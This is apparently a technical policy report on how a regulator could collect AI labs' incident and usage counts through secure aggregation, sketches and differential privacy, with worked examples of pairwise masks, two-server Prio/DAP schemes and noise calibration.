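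Boston's study of pay gaps is the best-known precedent. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which brings together the mayor's office and local employers, wanted payroll data to measure the gap between men's and women's pay. Businesses supported the idea but feared legal and commercial trouble if they shared the data, according to *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024). The outside organisations that the council asked to hold the data were worried about lawsuits too. Boston University solved this by offering secure computation. It ran a pilot in June 2015, and 110 employers had joined by March 2016, according to the university's *Calculating Gender Pay Equity*. By 2019 there were 260, according to the council's *2019 Report Highlights* (2019).

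Each employer adds a huge random number to each of its pay totals. It sends the disguised totals to the university's server and the random numbers to a third party, which adds them up and gives the university only their sum. Brown's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code* reports that the first full report covered 112,600 employees and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar a man earned. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* later put the figure at 79 cents, but it evidently didn't rise steadily. The university had announced a 30% fall in the gap in 2023, and if that fall left a gap of 21 cents, the earlier gap was about 30 cents, wider than in the first report. Some of the change may come from different employers taking part. A regulator adding up labs' incidents would have the same difficulty interpreting changes in the total whenever a lab joined or left.

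An employer that spotted an error in its spreadsheet could correct it and resubmit while the session was open, which was typically two weeks. Nobody else could check a single employer's figures for mistakes such as an extra zero.

The system also assumed that the university and the council would follow the protocol and not combine what they held. Himmelsbach and colleagues defend this choice because both organisations would have risked their reputations and legal liability by cheating, and because a simple protocol was easier to explain to business leaders. But David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, wrote in *Post-Meeting Thoughts on Responsible Sharing of Federal Data* (2019) that directly using protocols that rely on such assumptions "never makes sense in practice". Boston's choice seems reasonable for payroll averages, since neither organisation had much to gain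 by cheating, but frontier labs' figures would tempt more people.

MIT's SCRAM is closer to incident reporting. In 2020 it pooled data on 50 security incidents from several large companies (seven according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, six according to the project's later paper). A central server worked on the encrypted data, and each company then had to use its own key to help unlock the result. Three kinds of failure had each caused total losses of more than $1 million. One was communication through unauthorised ports, the network entry points that a company is supposed to keep shut. Every company had reported blocking these ports. A secure total can't show whether the companies had the safeguard and suffered losses anyway, or whether some of them overstated how well it worked.

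*Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues, 2022) reports that one company entered its data in the wrong format, which damaged the analysis. A later round collected figures from 25 companies on incidents between January 2021 and June 2023 that had cost more than $5,000. Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge in *Mind the Gap* that they could not clean the data in the usual way because they could not see individual entries. They relied on a checksum, an automatic check on each file before upload, which can catch a malformed file but not one that leaves out half a company's incidents. The round also produced 161 separate totals, which is a lot of material for the kind of inference Magrefty describes.

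Massachusetts has since combined secure computation with a legal duty to report. Employers with at least 100 staff must file workforce data with the state. The *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development, 2026) gives the results. The Boston University team received 2,294 submissions from private and nonprofit employers, could extract data from 1,962, and used 1,526. It analyzed the data using secure multiparty computation and added noise to the published counts, so that each has a 95% chance of being within 45 people of the original.

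In Massachusetts, employers sent in typed and handwritten forms that the team could read. The team found duplicates, wrong formats and forms that covered other states. It also compared each form's entries with its row and column totals and corrected by hand any discrepancy of more than 20 people. In SCRAM, such errors would have gone straight into the sum. The cryptography in Massachusetts protected the data during the analysis, after people had already seen it. Even with legal force behind the collection, the usable forms covered only about 37% of the relevant private workforce.

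A recent federal trial made less progress. Contractors tested secure computation for a planned National Secure Data Service using only synthetic data, which are artificial records with the statistical properties of real ones. Even so, America's DataHub's *Secure Multiparty Computation* reports that permission to use a bank's synthetic data was still unresolved after about three months. When the team finally examined one financial dataset, they found that it lacked variables the study needed, which the general description had not made clear. Most of the delay came from lawyers and data owners rather than the cryptographic software, which was comparatively mature. The team also concluded that organisations unwilling to share data without secure computation would probably refuse to release exact results.

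### Should the regulator see each lab's figure?

The main reason to hide individual figures is that organisations are more willing to report them. Boston's employers took part only once nobody else could read their payrolls. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* notes that companies had often refused to give details of their cyber losses to a trusted third party, partly because attackers might breach that party. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues add that organisations hold back their own data on attacks while benefiting from everyone else's. If labs can refuse to report, a total that includes all five may be better than individual figures from two.

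A regulator that sees only the total loses its simplest plausibility check, which is to compare each lab's figure with its previous one. Suppose the total was 50 incidents last quarter, 28 of them from Lab C, and is 34 this quarter. The regulator can see that the total fell by about a third but not which lab caused the drop, so it has to question all five labs, four of which have nothing to explain. With individual figures, it would see that Lab C went from 28 to 11 and know whom to ask. Comparing the labs with one another would help less here, because 11 incidents is unremarkable for a lab of Lab C's size.

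Secure computation can recover part of this check, since it isn't limited to sums. The labs could enter this quarter's and last quarter's figures, and the protocol could reveal how many labs' counts had fallen by more than half, or name those labs. But someone has to think of the test beforehand. In Boston, the university had to write code for each new indicator before a session began, and nobody could change the questions during the session. An official looking at five numbers can follow up on something no one had planned for. A lab that knew the threshold could also stay just above it by reporting 15 instead of 11.

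As a middle course, the regulator could collect each lab's figures in confidence and publish only aggregates, which needs no cryptography. Under the Massachusetts law, the state holds each employer's filing, keeps it out of public records and publishes only aggregates. As Evans points out, if everyone trusts one organisation, they can simply give it their data. The labs would have to accept the risk of leaks and of the regulator using the figures against them. In return, the regulator could catch honest mistakes, which the precedents suggest will be common.

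It seems better for a regulator with legal power over the labs to see each lab's figure in confidence and publish totals only when they don't expose anyone. A regulator without that power may have to accept seeing only the total.

No AI regulator has publicly reported using such a protocol to collect usage figures or incident counts. The nearest official step came from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government and develops voluntary standards. In March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for computing on data held by different organisations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the purpose is to evaluate AI systems when the models, the data or the test questions must stay confidential. The research may also inform ways to measure AI's effects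 on work and productivity, which is a little closer to usage figures, but the announcement doesn't mention collecting counts from labs.

CAISI also has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CIO Dive. If CAISI asked those five companies for a secure total, any four of them could together work out the fifth's figure once they knew the total.

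## Adding the numbers without revealing them

Cryptographers have three main ways to add numbers without revealing them. The labs can disguise their numbers with random masks that cancel out in the sum, split each number between servers, or encrypt the numbers in a form that still allows addition. Every method gives the same total, so the choice depends on whom the labs have to trust, what happens when a lab fails to report, and how much work the method takes.

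### Masks that cancel in pairs

Suppose Labs A, B and C had 12, 7 and 31 incidents and want the regulator to learn only the sum, 50. They agree to do all arithmetic modulo 10,000, which means adding or subtracting 10,000 until each result is between 0 and 9,999. Each pair of labs then picks a random number, called a mask, that nobody else knows. A and B pick 4,000, A and C pick 2,500, and B and C pick 6,150. Within each pair, one lab adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it.

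| Lab | Calculation | Number it sends |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 + 4,000 + 2,500 | 6,512 |
| B | 7 − 4,000 + 6,150 | 2,157 |
| C | 31 − 2,500 − 6,150 = −8,619 | 1,381 |

The three numbers add up to 10,050, which is 50 modulo 10,000. This is the sum of the labs' counts, because each mask was added once and subtracted once. The regulator can't work out Lab A's count of 12 from 6,512, because without knowing the masks, any count from 0 to 9,999 fits equally well.

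If Lab C enters 11 instead of its true count of 31, it sends 1,361 instead of 1,381, and the sum is 30. The regulator can't tell from the number it receives that the count is false, because the masks make both 1,361 and 1,381 look like random four-digit numbers.

The BBC system that Melis and colleagues designed works this way, and they adapted it from a protocol that Kursawe and colleagues had proposed for smart electricity meters. Its users never have to meet to agree on masks. Each source *i* picks a secret number *x*ᵢ and publishes *g*^*x*ᵢ, where *g* is a public element of a mathematical group in which raising to a power is easy and undoing it is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible. Source *i* raises source *j*'s published value to its own secret power, and source *j* does the reverse. Both arrive at *g*^(*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ), which nobody can compute from the published values alone. They feed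 this shared value and the number of the reporting round, *s*, into a hash function *H*, which turns them into a random-looking mask:

*m*ᵢⱼ = *H*(*g*^(*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ), *s*)

Source *i* then disguises its count *n*ᵢ and sends

*b*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ + (sum of *m*ᵢⱼ for all *j* > *i*) − (sum of *m*ᵢⱼ for all *j* < *i*), modulo *M*.

The round number lets the labs generate new masks every quarter after exchanging keys only once. If they reused the old masks, and Lab C sent 1,381 one quarter and 1,364 the next, it would reveal that its count had fallen by 17.

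The modulus *M* has to be larger than any possible total. Melis and colleagues used 2³², or about 4.29 billion, which was large enough for television viewing figures but would only just hold the five labs' 4 billion conversations. If the labs had 4.4 billion in the next quarter, the total would wrap around and the regulator would see about 105 million.

This method needs no outside party. If some labs conspire with the regulator, they can remove the masks they share with the other labs, but they learn only what they could have found by subtracting their own counts from the total. The guarantee assumes that everyone follows the protocol, even if they are curious about the data. Melis and colleagues left the case of a dishonest recipient to future work. Their system can use the recipient to distribute the published keys, so a dishonest regulator could substitute its own and learn every mask.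 Five labs can prevent this by exchanging keys directly.

### A lab that is missing, or only late

If Lab C sends nothing, the masks that Labs A and B share with it don't cancel. The regulator adds A's 6,512 and B's 2,157 and gets 8,669, a useless total. Melis and colleagues recover the sum by telling the remaining sources who is missing and asking each for the masks it shared with the missing source. Lab A reveals 2,500 and Lab B reveals 6,150. The regulator subtracts both and gets 19, the correct sum for A and B.

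But suppose Lab C's message was only delayed, and 1,381 arrives an hour later. The regulator now knows both of Lab C's masks. It adds them back and gets 10,031, which reveals Lab C's count of 31. A dishonest regulator could cause this by pretending the message never came.

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) solves the problem with a second mask. Lab C picks another random number, say 3,300, adds it too, and sends 4,681. Before sending, it splits each of its masks into pieces and shares them among the other labs. A set number of pieces together reveal a mask, and fewer reveal nothing. The other labs hand over their pieces of the 3,300 if Lab C's message arrives, or their pieces of its pairwise masks if it doesn't. *FederBoost* (2020), which describes a system for training models jointly, explains that an honest lab never hands over both kinds of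 piece for the same lab. If 4,681 arrives after the regulator has already recovered Lab C's pairwise masks, the regulator can subtract only those, leaving 3,331, which still hides Lab C's figure.

If fewer pieces are needed to rebuild a mask, the sum can be computed with more labs absent, but a smaller group of conspirators can also unmask everyone else. *LightSecAgg* (2021) gives the condition for this type of protocol as *N* − *D* > *T*, where *N* is the number of sources, *D* the number that may drop out and *T* the number that may conspire. With five labs, a protocol that allows for two absences can protect against at most two conspirators.

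That machinery is for phones, which often lose their connection. *FederBoost* leaves most of it out because it assumes its participants are large organisations that won't drop out halfway. The same assumption seems reasonable for five labs with a reporting deadline. If a lab missed the deadline, the regulator could discard the messages and start again with fresh masks, and nobody would have to reveal an old mask.

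### Shares sent to two servers

The labs can avoid pairwise masks altogether if there are two servers that won't cooperate against them. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017), in *Prio*, describe the basic scheme in three steps, which work for any number of servers from two upwards:

1. Each source splits its number *x* into random shares that add up to *x* modulo *p*, a public prime number, and sends one share to each server.
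2. Each server adds every share it receives to a running total.
3. The servers publish their running totals, which add up to the sum of the sources' numbers.

A prime modulus matters for checking the numbers' form but not for adding them, so this example can also use 10,000. All five labs report, and Lab C enters its false figure of 11.

| Lab | Number entered | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
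|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8,304 | 1,708 |
| B | 7 | 1,957 | 8,050 |
| C | 11 | 6,420 | 3,591 |
| D | 0 | 3,318 | 6,682 |
| E | 4 | 9,076 | 928 |
| Total, modulo 10,000 | 34 | 9,075 | 959 |

The regulator adds 9,075 and 959 and gets 10,034, which wraps around to 34. Server 1 can't learn anything about Lab C's count from 6,420, even with unlimited computing power, because each possible count goes with exactly one value of the missing share. This guarantee is stronger than the one for pairwise masks, which depends on a mathematical problem staying hard. The labs still need ordinary encryption to protect the shares in transit. Privacy requires at least one honest server, and a correct total requires all of them to be honest.

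A missing lab doesn't disrupt this method, because its shares are absent from both columns. However, the servers must agree on which labs they have counted. If server 2 left out Lab C's share while server 1 included it, the result would be 6,443, which is neither the total with Lab C nor the total without it. If a server is missing, there is no result.

A lab's absence from a run can still reveal its figures, as can a late correction. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh describe an "intersection attack", in which someone forces one source offline and compares the totals with and without it. Incident counts for a past quarter don't change between runs, so the difference between the totals would be the missing lab's exact count.

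The Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP), a draft internet standard by Geoghegan and colleagues, specifies the messages that servers exchange to run this scheme. It has four roles: the client, which supplies a number; the leader and the helper, the two aggregators; and the collector, which receives the result. Lab C would encrypt 6,420 for the leader and 3,591 for the helper, attach a random report number, and send everything to the leader. The leader passes on the helper's share, which it can't read or alter. When the regulator, as collector, asks for the total, the helper first checks that its report count and a checksum of its report numbers match the leader's. This check would catch the mismatch that produced 6,443. Each server then encrypts its total for the regulator, who adds the two.

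DAP also prevents the intersection attack by collecting each batch of reports only once, after which the servers reject any further reports for that batch. This protects a late lab's privacy, but it would also stop an honest lab from correcting its count for a closed quarter.

### Encryption that allows addition

With additively homomorphic encryption, anyone can combine encrypted numbers into an encryption of their sum. Melis and colleagues used a version of El Gamal encryption to collect statistics from the Tor anonymity network, with several authorities holding parts of the decryption key.

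Suppose the authorities are a university, an audit firm and the regulator. Each picks a secret *z* and publishes *g*^*z*. Multiplying the three published values gives the joint public key, *K* = *g*^(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃), though no authority knows the sum in the exponent. A lab encrypts its count *n* by picking a random number *r* and computing the pair

(*g*^*r*, *K*^*r* × *h*^*n*),

where *h* is another public element of the group. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so multiplying the five labs' pairs together gives

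(*g*^*R*, *K*^*R* × *h*^34),

where *R* is the sum of the random numbers. To decrypt this, each authority raises *g*^*R* to its own secret power. The product of the three results is *K*^*R*, and dividing it out leaves *h*^34. The authorities can find the 34 in a table of powers of *h* that they have prepared in advance.

*Heli* (Lehmkuhl, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the search for the total takes a number of steps roughly equal to the square root of the largest possible total. For a maximum of 4 billion conversations, that is about 63,000 steps, or a second or two on an ordinary processor.

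An individual count stays secret as long as one authority refuses to help decrypt it, but an authority can't tell an encrypted count from an encrypted sum by looking at it. Lehmkuhl and colleagues point out that if one server does the adding and another the decrypting, the first can submit Lab C's ciphertext alone, call it the total, and learn that Lab C's count is 11. With few sources, each authority can prevent this by multiplying the ciphertexts itself and helping to decrypt only its own result. In the Tor system, each authority did this kind of addition for 1,200 sources in under 1.5 seconds.

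Lehmkuhl and colleagues propose a special form of encryption for adding figures from millions of sources. The decrypting server gives each source its own key when the source joins, and only the sum of all those keys decrypts the total, so decryption fails if the adding server has left anyone out. The adding server may declare some sources offline, and the decrypting server then removes their keys from the sum. But if the rules allow up to 1,000 absences, a dishonest adding server can exclude that many sources without detection. With five labs, the rules could allow no absences.

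As with the two servers, a missing lab doesn't prevent the other labs' counts from being added, because only the ciphertexts that arrive are multiplied together. If one authority loses its key, none of the totals can be decrypted. The authorities could divide the key so that any two of the three can decrypt the totals, but those two could then also read each lab's count.

### What the methods cost

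Any of these methods needs negligible computation to add one count from each of five labs. The amount of computation matters only when the figures come from users' devices, and most of the measurements come from tests with such devices.

| System | Test | Work for each source | Work for the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise masks (Melis and colleagues) | 1,000 users with 4,896 counters each | 27 seconds, 20 KB sent | 0.78 seconds |
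| Split-key encryption (Melis and colleagues) | 1,200 sources with 165 counters each | 11 KB sent | 1.46 seconds at each authority |
| Prio (Lehmkuhl and colleagues) | 10 million devices with 32 yes-or-no answers each | 0.24 milliseconds, 1 KB sent | 31 cents for both servers |
| Heli (Lehmkuhl and colleagues) | The same | 8.7 milliseconds, 6.6 KB sent | $1.13 for one server, 0.000025 cents for the other |

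The times come from machines ranging from an old laptop to 96-processor cloud servers, so only those in the last two rows are directly comparable. The sizes are easier to compare. A masked counter takes 4 bytes, and an encrypted one takes about 66.

Pairwise masks are slow with many users because each user needs a mask for every other user and every counter. Melis and colleagues therefore suggest groups of 100 to 1,000 people. The recipient then sees each group's total, so a user hides only among the others in their group. More recent designs avoid grouping by sharing the extra work among a few participants. Willow, published in 2025, lets each device send a single message to one server while a small committee helps check the sum. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the committee's work. According to Lehmkuhl and colleagues, however, a malicious server can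 still learn one honest device's number in Willow by dropping other submissions and adding fake ones.

Two servers scale much better. When Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh tested Prio in 2017 with five servers in the United States and Europe, adding privacy protection alone cut the rate from 14,688 submissions a second to 2,687. Nine years later, Lehmkuhl and colleagues could add up 32 answers from each of 10 million devices in 50 seconds, with a tenth of the devices offline. At 31 cents a run, a regulator could ask people about their use of AI every day for about $113 a year in server costs, so the expense of computing does not explain why these systems are rare.

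### Who could run the servers

Finding the second operator is probably the harder problem. Lehmkuhl and colleagues know of only one organisation that offers the service today, the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group's Divvi Up. It charges a fee and negotiates a contract with each customer, which Lehmkuhl and colleagues call severe barriers to casual use. They designed Heli so that a nonprofit could run the server that is cheap to operate for thousands of applications, free of charge. A regulator can afford a fee and is used to contracts, so it could hire Divvi Up or, as Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest for large companies, an external auditor.

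If the regulator runs the other server itself, the outside operator has to guard especially against invented reports. If the rules require at least five reports in a batch, a dishonest leader could combine Lab C's report with four invented reports of zero, and the total would be Lab C's number. Geoghegan and colleagues discuss such attacks and suggest that aggregators authenticate their sources. This is simple with five labs. Each lab signs its report, and the outside operator releases its share of the total only after checking signatures from five different labs. If the outside operator is the helper, the signature has to travel inside the report, because the helper receives nothing directly from the labs.

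The regulator's legal powers threaten the split more than its server does. If the regulator can order the outside operator to hand over its shares, the labs' privacy depends on the regulator's restraint, not cryptography. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest that multinational companies put their servers in different countries, so that police who seize the servers in one country can't identify users. Labs might ask for the same arrangement, or for a law that forbids such an order. They should also ask the operator to delete each share as soon as it has added it. DAP needs only the running total and a list of report numbers, so an order a week later would yield nothing about any single lab.

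If both operators keep their data with the same cloud supplier, that supplier could add 6,420 and 3,591 to read Lab C's 11. This is easy to overlook because the contract would still name two independent operators, so the regulator has to ask where each one keeps its data, including backups. The published Prio and Heli experiments ran all their servers at Amazon, which is fine for measuring speed but would be a poor arrangement for real reports.

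Alternatively, each lab could run a server. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest this for organisations that pool their customers' data, so that each has to trust only itself. DAP doesn't support this because it requires exactly two aggregators. Each lab could also still subtract its own numbers from the total. Stanislav Smyshlyaev, who steered a related draft through review, pointed out in August 2026 that one honest server therefore protects nobody if two organisations are the only servers and the only sources (IRTF page for *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, 2026).

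For five labs, pairwise masks seem the best choice because they need no outside operator and the labs can easily repeat a failed run. Two servers make more sense when the numbers come from users' devices.

### The state of the standards

As of November 2026, the two documents that would standardise the two-server method were still drafts. Neither had become an RFC, the final published form of an internet standard or specification. DAP was at draft 20, dated October 21, 2026. It depends on the other document, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (VDAF) (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), which specifies how to split, check and add the numbers. Prio3, an updated version of Prio, is one of VDAF's two concrete methods.

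VDAF is closer to publication than DAP. Draft 22 appeared on August 14, and the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the IETF's research counterpart, put it to a final poll on October 18. By the end of the month, three reviewers had recorded "no objection". DAP was still waiting for a document it refers to, its write-up and another revision. The working group had once planned to submit DAP in December 2023.

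A regulator could start without the RFCs, since Divvi Up and the internet company Cloudflare have both published working code for VDAF. But it would have to ensure that both operators used the same draft. A January 2026 revision of VDAF changed the message format, so software written for the previous draft did not work with the new one. Under their own terms, the drafts should be cited only as "work in progress", which makes them awkward to write into a regulation. Once published, VDAF will be an informational document, and only DAP is on track to become a formal standard.

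## Reporting by category: sketches, added noise and rare incidents

A regulator that receives only the total of 54 can't see what kinds of systems the models broke into, or what people otherwise used the models for. The protocols that add one number from each lab can also add a list of numbers from each. Suppose the labs agree on 40 categories of incident, such as break-ins at hospitals, banks and schools. Each lab submits 40 counts in the agreed order, and the aggregators add up each position separately. The draft IRTF specification includes Prio3SumVec, which adds lists of whole numbers, and Prio3Histogram, which counts sources that each belong in exactly one category.

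Exact lists become impractical when there are too many categories. If a regulator wants usage broken down by 1,000 tasks, 200 countries and 100 languages, there are 20 million combinations to count. Five labs could each send 20 million counters, about 160 megabytes, without much trouble, but sending that much from each of millions of phones would be difficult. Phones can instead send a sketch, a small table of counters used to estimate how often each of a very large number of items occurs.

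### How a sketch works

*An Improved Data Stream Summary* (Cormode and Muthukrishnan, 2003) introduced the Count-Min Sketch to summarise streams of data too large to store, such as internet traffic. The sketch is a table of counters with *d* rows and *w* columns, all starting at zero. Each row has its own hash function, which assigns each category to a fixed but random-looking column. To record a conversation, a source adds one to the counter for its category in every row. There are far fewer columns than categories, so many categories share a counter.

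To estimate a category's count, the regulator looks up its counter in each row and takes the smallest. Other categories can only increase a counter, so the smallest one is closest to the true count. Suppose a source records 78 conversations: 50 about programming, 20 about translation, 5 about recipes and 3 about legal advice.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 55 (programming, recipes) | 0 | 20 (translation) | 3 (legal advice) |
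| Row 2 | 0 | 70 (programming, translation) | 0 | 8 (recipes, legal advice) |

The estimate for translation is 20, the smaller of 20 and 70, and is correct. Programming comes out as 55 instead of 50, and recipes as 8 instead of 5. The errors are similar in size, but the programming estimate is 10% too high and the recipes estimate is 60% too high.

Cormode and Muthukrishnan proved that the estimate is never too low and that, with a probability of at least 1 − *e*^−*d*, it is too high by no more than

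(*e* / *w*) × (the total of all counts),

where *e* is about 2.718. The proof is short. Any other category has a 1 in *w* chance of landing in the same column, so a counter contains, on average, at most 1/*w* of the total that belongs to other categories. A quantity that can't be negative has at most a 1 in *e* chance of exceeding *e* times its average. The estimate breaks the bound only if this happens in every row, and the probability of that is at most *e*^−*d*. Five rows are therefore enough for better than 99% confidence.

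Sketches suit secure aggregation because adding the tables from many sources, counter by counter, gives exactly the table that one source would have made from all the conversations. The aggregators can do this while the counters are still masked or split into shares. But every source must use the same hash functions and the same category names. A lab that writes "coding" where the others write "programming" would add its conversations to the wrong counters, and nobody could see the error in a masked table.

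*Finding Frequent Items in Data Streams*, by Charikar, Chen and Farach-Colton, presents the Count Sketch, which was designed for jobs such as finding a search engine's most common queries. It reduces the error by letting categories that share a counter cancel each other out. An extra hash function in each row gives every category a plus or a minus sign, and a source adds one to the counter for a plus and subtracts one for a minus. To estimate a category's count, the regulator multiplies its counter in each row by its sign and takes the median of the results. Charikar and colleagues prefer the median to the mean because a very popular category can still badly distort the estimates in rows where it shares a counter.

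Errors in a Count Sketch can go in either direction. Their typical size in one row is about

√(sum of the squared counts / *w*).

This error is usually much smaller than the Count-Min error when many categories are similar in size. Charikar and colleagues also point out that one sketch can be subtracted from another, so a regulator could subtract last quarter's combined table from this quarter's to look for the uses that had grown the most.

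### Common uses

Melis and colleagues used a Count-Min Sketch in their BBC system. iPlayer had about 700 programmes, so there were roughly 245,000 pairs of programmes that a viewer might have watched. The researchers accepted an error of up to 1% of the total, with a 1% chance of a larger error, which gave a table of 18 rows and 272 columns. They needed more rows than for a single estimate because they wanted the bound to hold for all the pairs at once. Each viewer sent 4,896 counters instead of 245,000, which reduced the data from 960 kilobytes to about 20. In a larger test, with 1,000 users and 1,000 programmes, the sketch cut the time to mask one user's data from almost 50 minutes to 28 seconds.

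The loss of accuracy was very small in two tests. The first simulated a million viewers, with a few programmes far more popular than the rest, and the estimates for the 50 most common pairs were almost indistinguishable from the true counts. The second used the movements of 536 San Francisco taxis and gave similar results for the 100 busiest squares of a 10,000-square map. Both tests looked only at the most frequent items, which are the easiest to estimate with a sketch.

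That is good enough for usage figures. For the 20 million combinations of task, country and language, a table of 22 rows and 27,183 columns has about 598,000 counters, 3% of the number needed to count each combination separately. With 4 billion conversations, it would overcount a combination by at most 400,000, again with 99% confidence for the whole list. The count for a combination with 40 million conversations would then be at most 1% too high.

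### Why rare incidents need exact counters

The same bound makes sketches useless for finding a few incidents among billions of ordinary conversations. If the five labs put all 4 billion conversations into a table as wide as the BBC's, it could overcount any category by up to 40 million. Even the typical error would be large. With 272 columns, the average counter would contain 14.7 million conversations, so a category with 54 incidents would probably come out in the millions. A Count Sketch would do better, but its typical error in one row would still be far too large, at about 2.4 million if the conversations were spread evenly over 10,000 uses.

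A wider table doesn't solve the problem, because each row would need about 2.2 billion columns to keep the overcount to 5. That is more than half the number of conversations.

The labs could instead make a sketch of the incidents alone. The table has only 54 incidents, so 1% of the total is 0.54, less than one incident, and the estimates would almost certainly be exact. But for 40 categories, the sketch would need 9 rows of 272 columns, or 2,448 counters, while exact counting would need only 40 and be simpler. A sketch of incidents makes sense only if there are too many possible categories to list, for example if the labs want to record the web address of every system that a model entered.

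Even exact counters can only add up what the labs found, and the labs' classifiers may introduce larger errors than any sketch does.

### Distinct people and common strings

Adding up the labs' user numbers counts some people more than once, but the labs can avoid this by using a different table. Each lab starts with a row of zeros, hashes each user's email address to a position in the row, and sets that position to one, however often the person uses the model. The same address gives the same position at every lab, so after the secure sum, any position above zero represents at least one person.

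Some people share a position, so the regulator has to estimate the number of people from the number of positions that are still empty. If *z* of the *m* positions are empty, the estimate is *m* × ln(*m*/*z*). With 1,000 positions and 368 of them empty, the estimate is about 1,000 people. Someone who signs up with a different address at each lab will still count more than once.

A regulator may not know the categories in advance, for example when it wants to find out which AI models people run on their own laptops, including models it has never heard of. Poplar1, the other method in the IRTF specification, finds every string that at least *T* sources hold. Each laptop writes the model's name as a string of zeros and ones and splits it between two servers. The regulator first asks how many strings begin with 0 and how many with 1. It keeps each beginning that has at least *T* matches, extends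 it by a 0 and by a 1, and asks again, until it reaches the full strings.

In *PLASMA*, Mouris, Sarkar and Tsoutsos describe a faster system of this type and test it on finding the web addresses that crash the most browsers. With a million clients, it took about five minutes and less than a dollar to find every address responsible for more than 1% of crashes. It uses three servers instead of two, so that one dishonest server can't change the result undetected, as it could in the system behind Poplar1.

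Poplar1 also reveals more than the final list, because the servers and the regulator see how many strings start with each prefix they try. If the regulator conspires with one server, they can steer the search towards a string that only one person holds. The IRTF draft therefore recommends adding noise in every application of this kind. A search for common strings would also be poor at finding new types of incident, since it drops everything below the threshold and a new type may occur only once.

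### Minimum batch sizes

An exact count can expose someone if too few people contributed to it. A minimum batch size is meant to prevent this, but the minimum applies to reports rather than people, so a single phone that sends 1,000 reports can meet a minimum of 1,000 by itself unless the aggregators also check the sources. Even if they do, an attacker who already knows 999 of the 1,000 numbers in a batch can subtract them from the exact total to learn the last one.

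Analysts often also set a minimum size for each category. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to create or edit images. They sorted these into about 800 groups, such as particular social media trends, without looking at any individual image or prompt. As an extra precaution, they dropped every group with fewer than 50 conversations.

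A fixed cut-off can leak information too. If the cut-off is 50 and a reader already knows of 49 conversations in a published group, they can infer that there was at least one more. The Gemini study used Urania, a system by Liu and colleagues that avoids this by adding noise to a group's size before comparing it with the cut-off.

With a cut-off of 50 for publishing incident counts, Lab C could hide every lab's incidents by under-reporting its own. The true total of 54 would be published, but if Lab C submitted 11 incidents instead of 31, the total would fall to 34 and would be withheld.

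### Noise that hides a person or a lab

Differential privacy, which Urania relies on, adds enough random noise to protect people even from an attacker who knows every other number. Formally, let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of data that differ by one contributor, and let *M* be the procedure that computes the noisy result. *M* is differentially private with privacy parameter ε if, for every set *E* of possible results,

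Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *E*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *E*].

Liu and colleagues use a slightly looser version that adds a small constant to the right-hand side. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. When ε is 1, no result is more than 2.72 times as likely with a given person in the data as without. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that this person was involved in an incident could be at most 73% sure after seeing the result.

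The usual noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its standard deviation has to be

√2 × *S* / ε,

where *S* is the most that one contributor can change the result. Everything therefore depends on whom the noise is supposed to hide. Suppose all five labs are honest and ε is 1.

| Whom the noise hides | Most they can change the total | Standard deviation of the noise | Effect on the total of 54 |
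|---|---|---|---|
| Any one person, counted at most once | 1 | About 1.4 | Nearly always between 51 and 57 |
| Any one lab, with a figure from 0 to 1,023 | 1,023 | About 1,450 | Below zero almost half the time |

Adding enough noise to hide any one person's contribution reduces the total's accuracy very little, provided that the labs count each person at most once. If one customer's agents could account for ten incidents, the noise would have to be ten times as large. The noise needed to hide a whole lab's contribution would make the total useless.

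Lowering the maximum figure each lab can report wouldn't help much. If the maximum were 50 incidents, the standard deviation of the noise would be about 71, which is still more than the total, and a lab with 80 incidents would have to report 50. Weakening the privacy guarantee wouldn't help either. To bring the standard deviation down to 5 with figures of up to 1,023, ε would have to be about 289, and *e*^289 is so large that the guarantee would be meaningless.

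Noise large enough to hide one person does not stop the other labs from working out Lab C's figure. Labs A, B, D and E can add up their own counts and subtract the sum, 23, from the published total, which gives them Lab C's 31 to within about 3. A whole lab's figure is hard to hide because there are only five labs. If 10,000 business customers each reported between 0 and 1,023 incidents, and the total was a million, the same method could hide any one company's whole figure with noise of 1,450, which would change the total by only about 0.15%.

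Someone also has to be trusted to add the noise. Each source could add its own before reporting, but the combined noise from a million phones would have a standard deviation of about 1,400, even if each phone had only a zero or a one to hide. Secure aggregation lets the aggregators add noise once, to the sum. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest that each aggregator add enough noise to protect people even if the other is dishonest. For hiding one person, this raises the standard deviation of the total noise from about 1.4 to 2.

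### Categories and repeated reports

Each new statistic about the same person weakens the privacy guarantee. If a regulator publishes two such figures, each with a privacy parameter of 1, the combined parameter can be as high as 2. Liu and colleagues add the parameters for three steps: grouping the conversations, estimating the size of each group and choosing the keywords that describe it.

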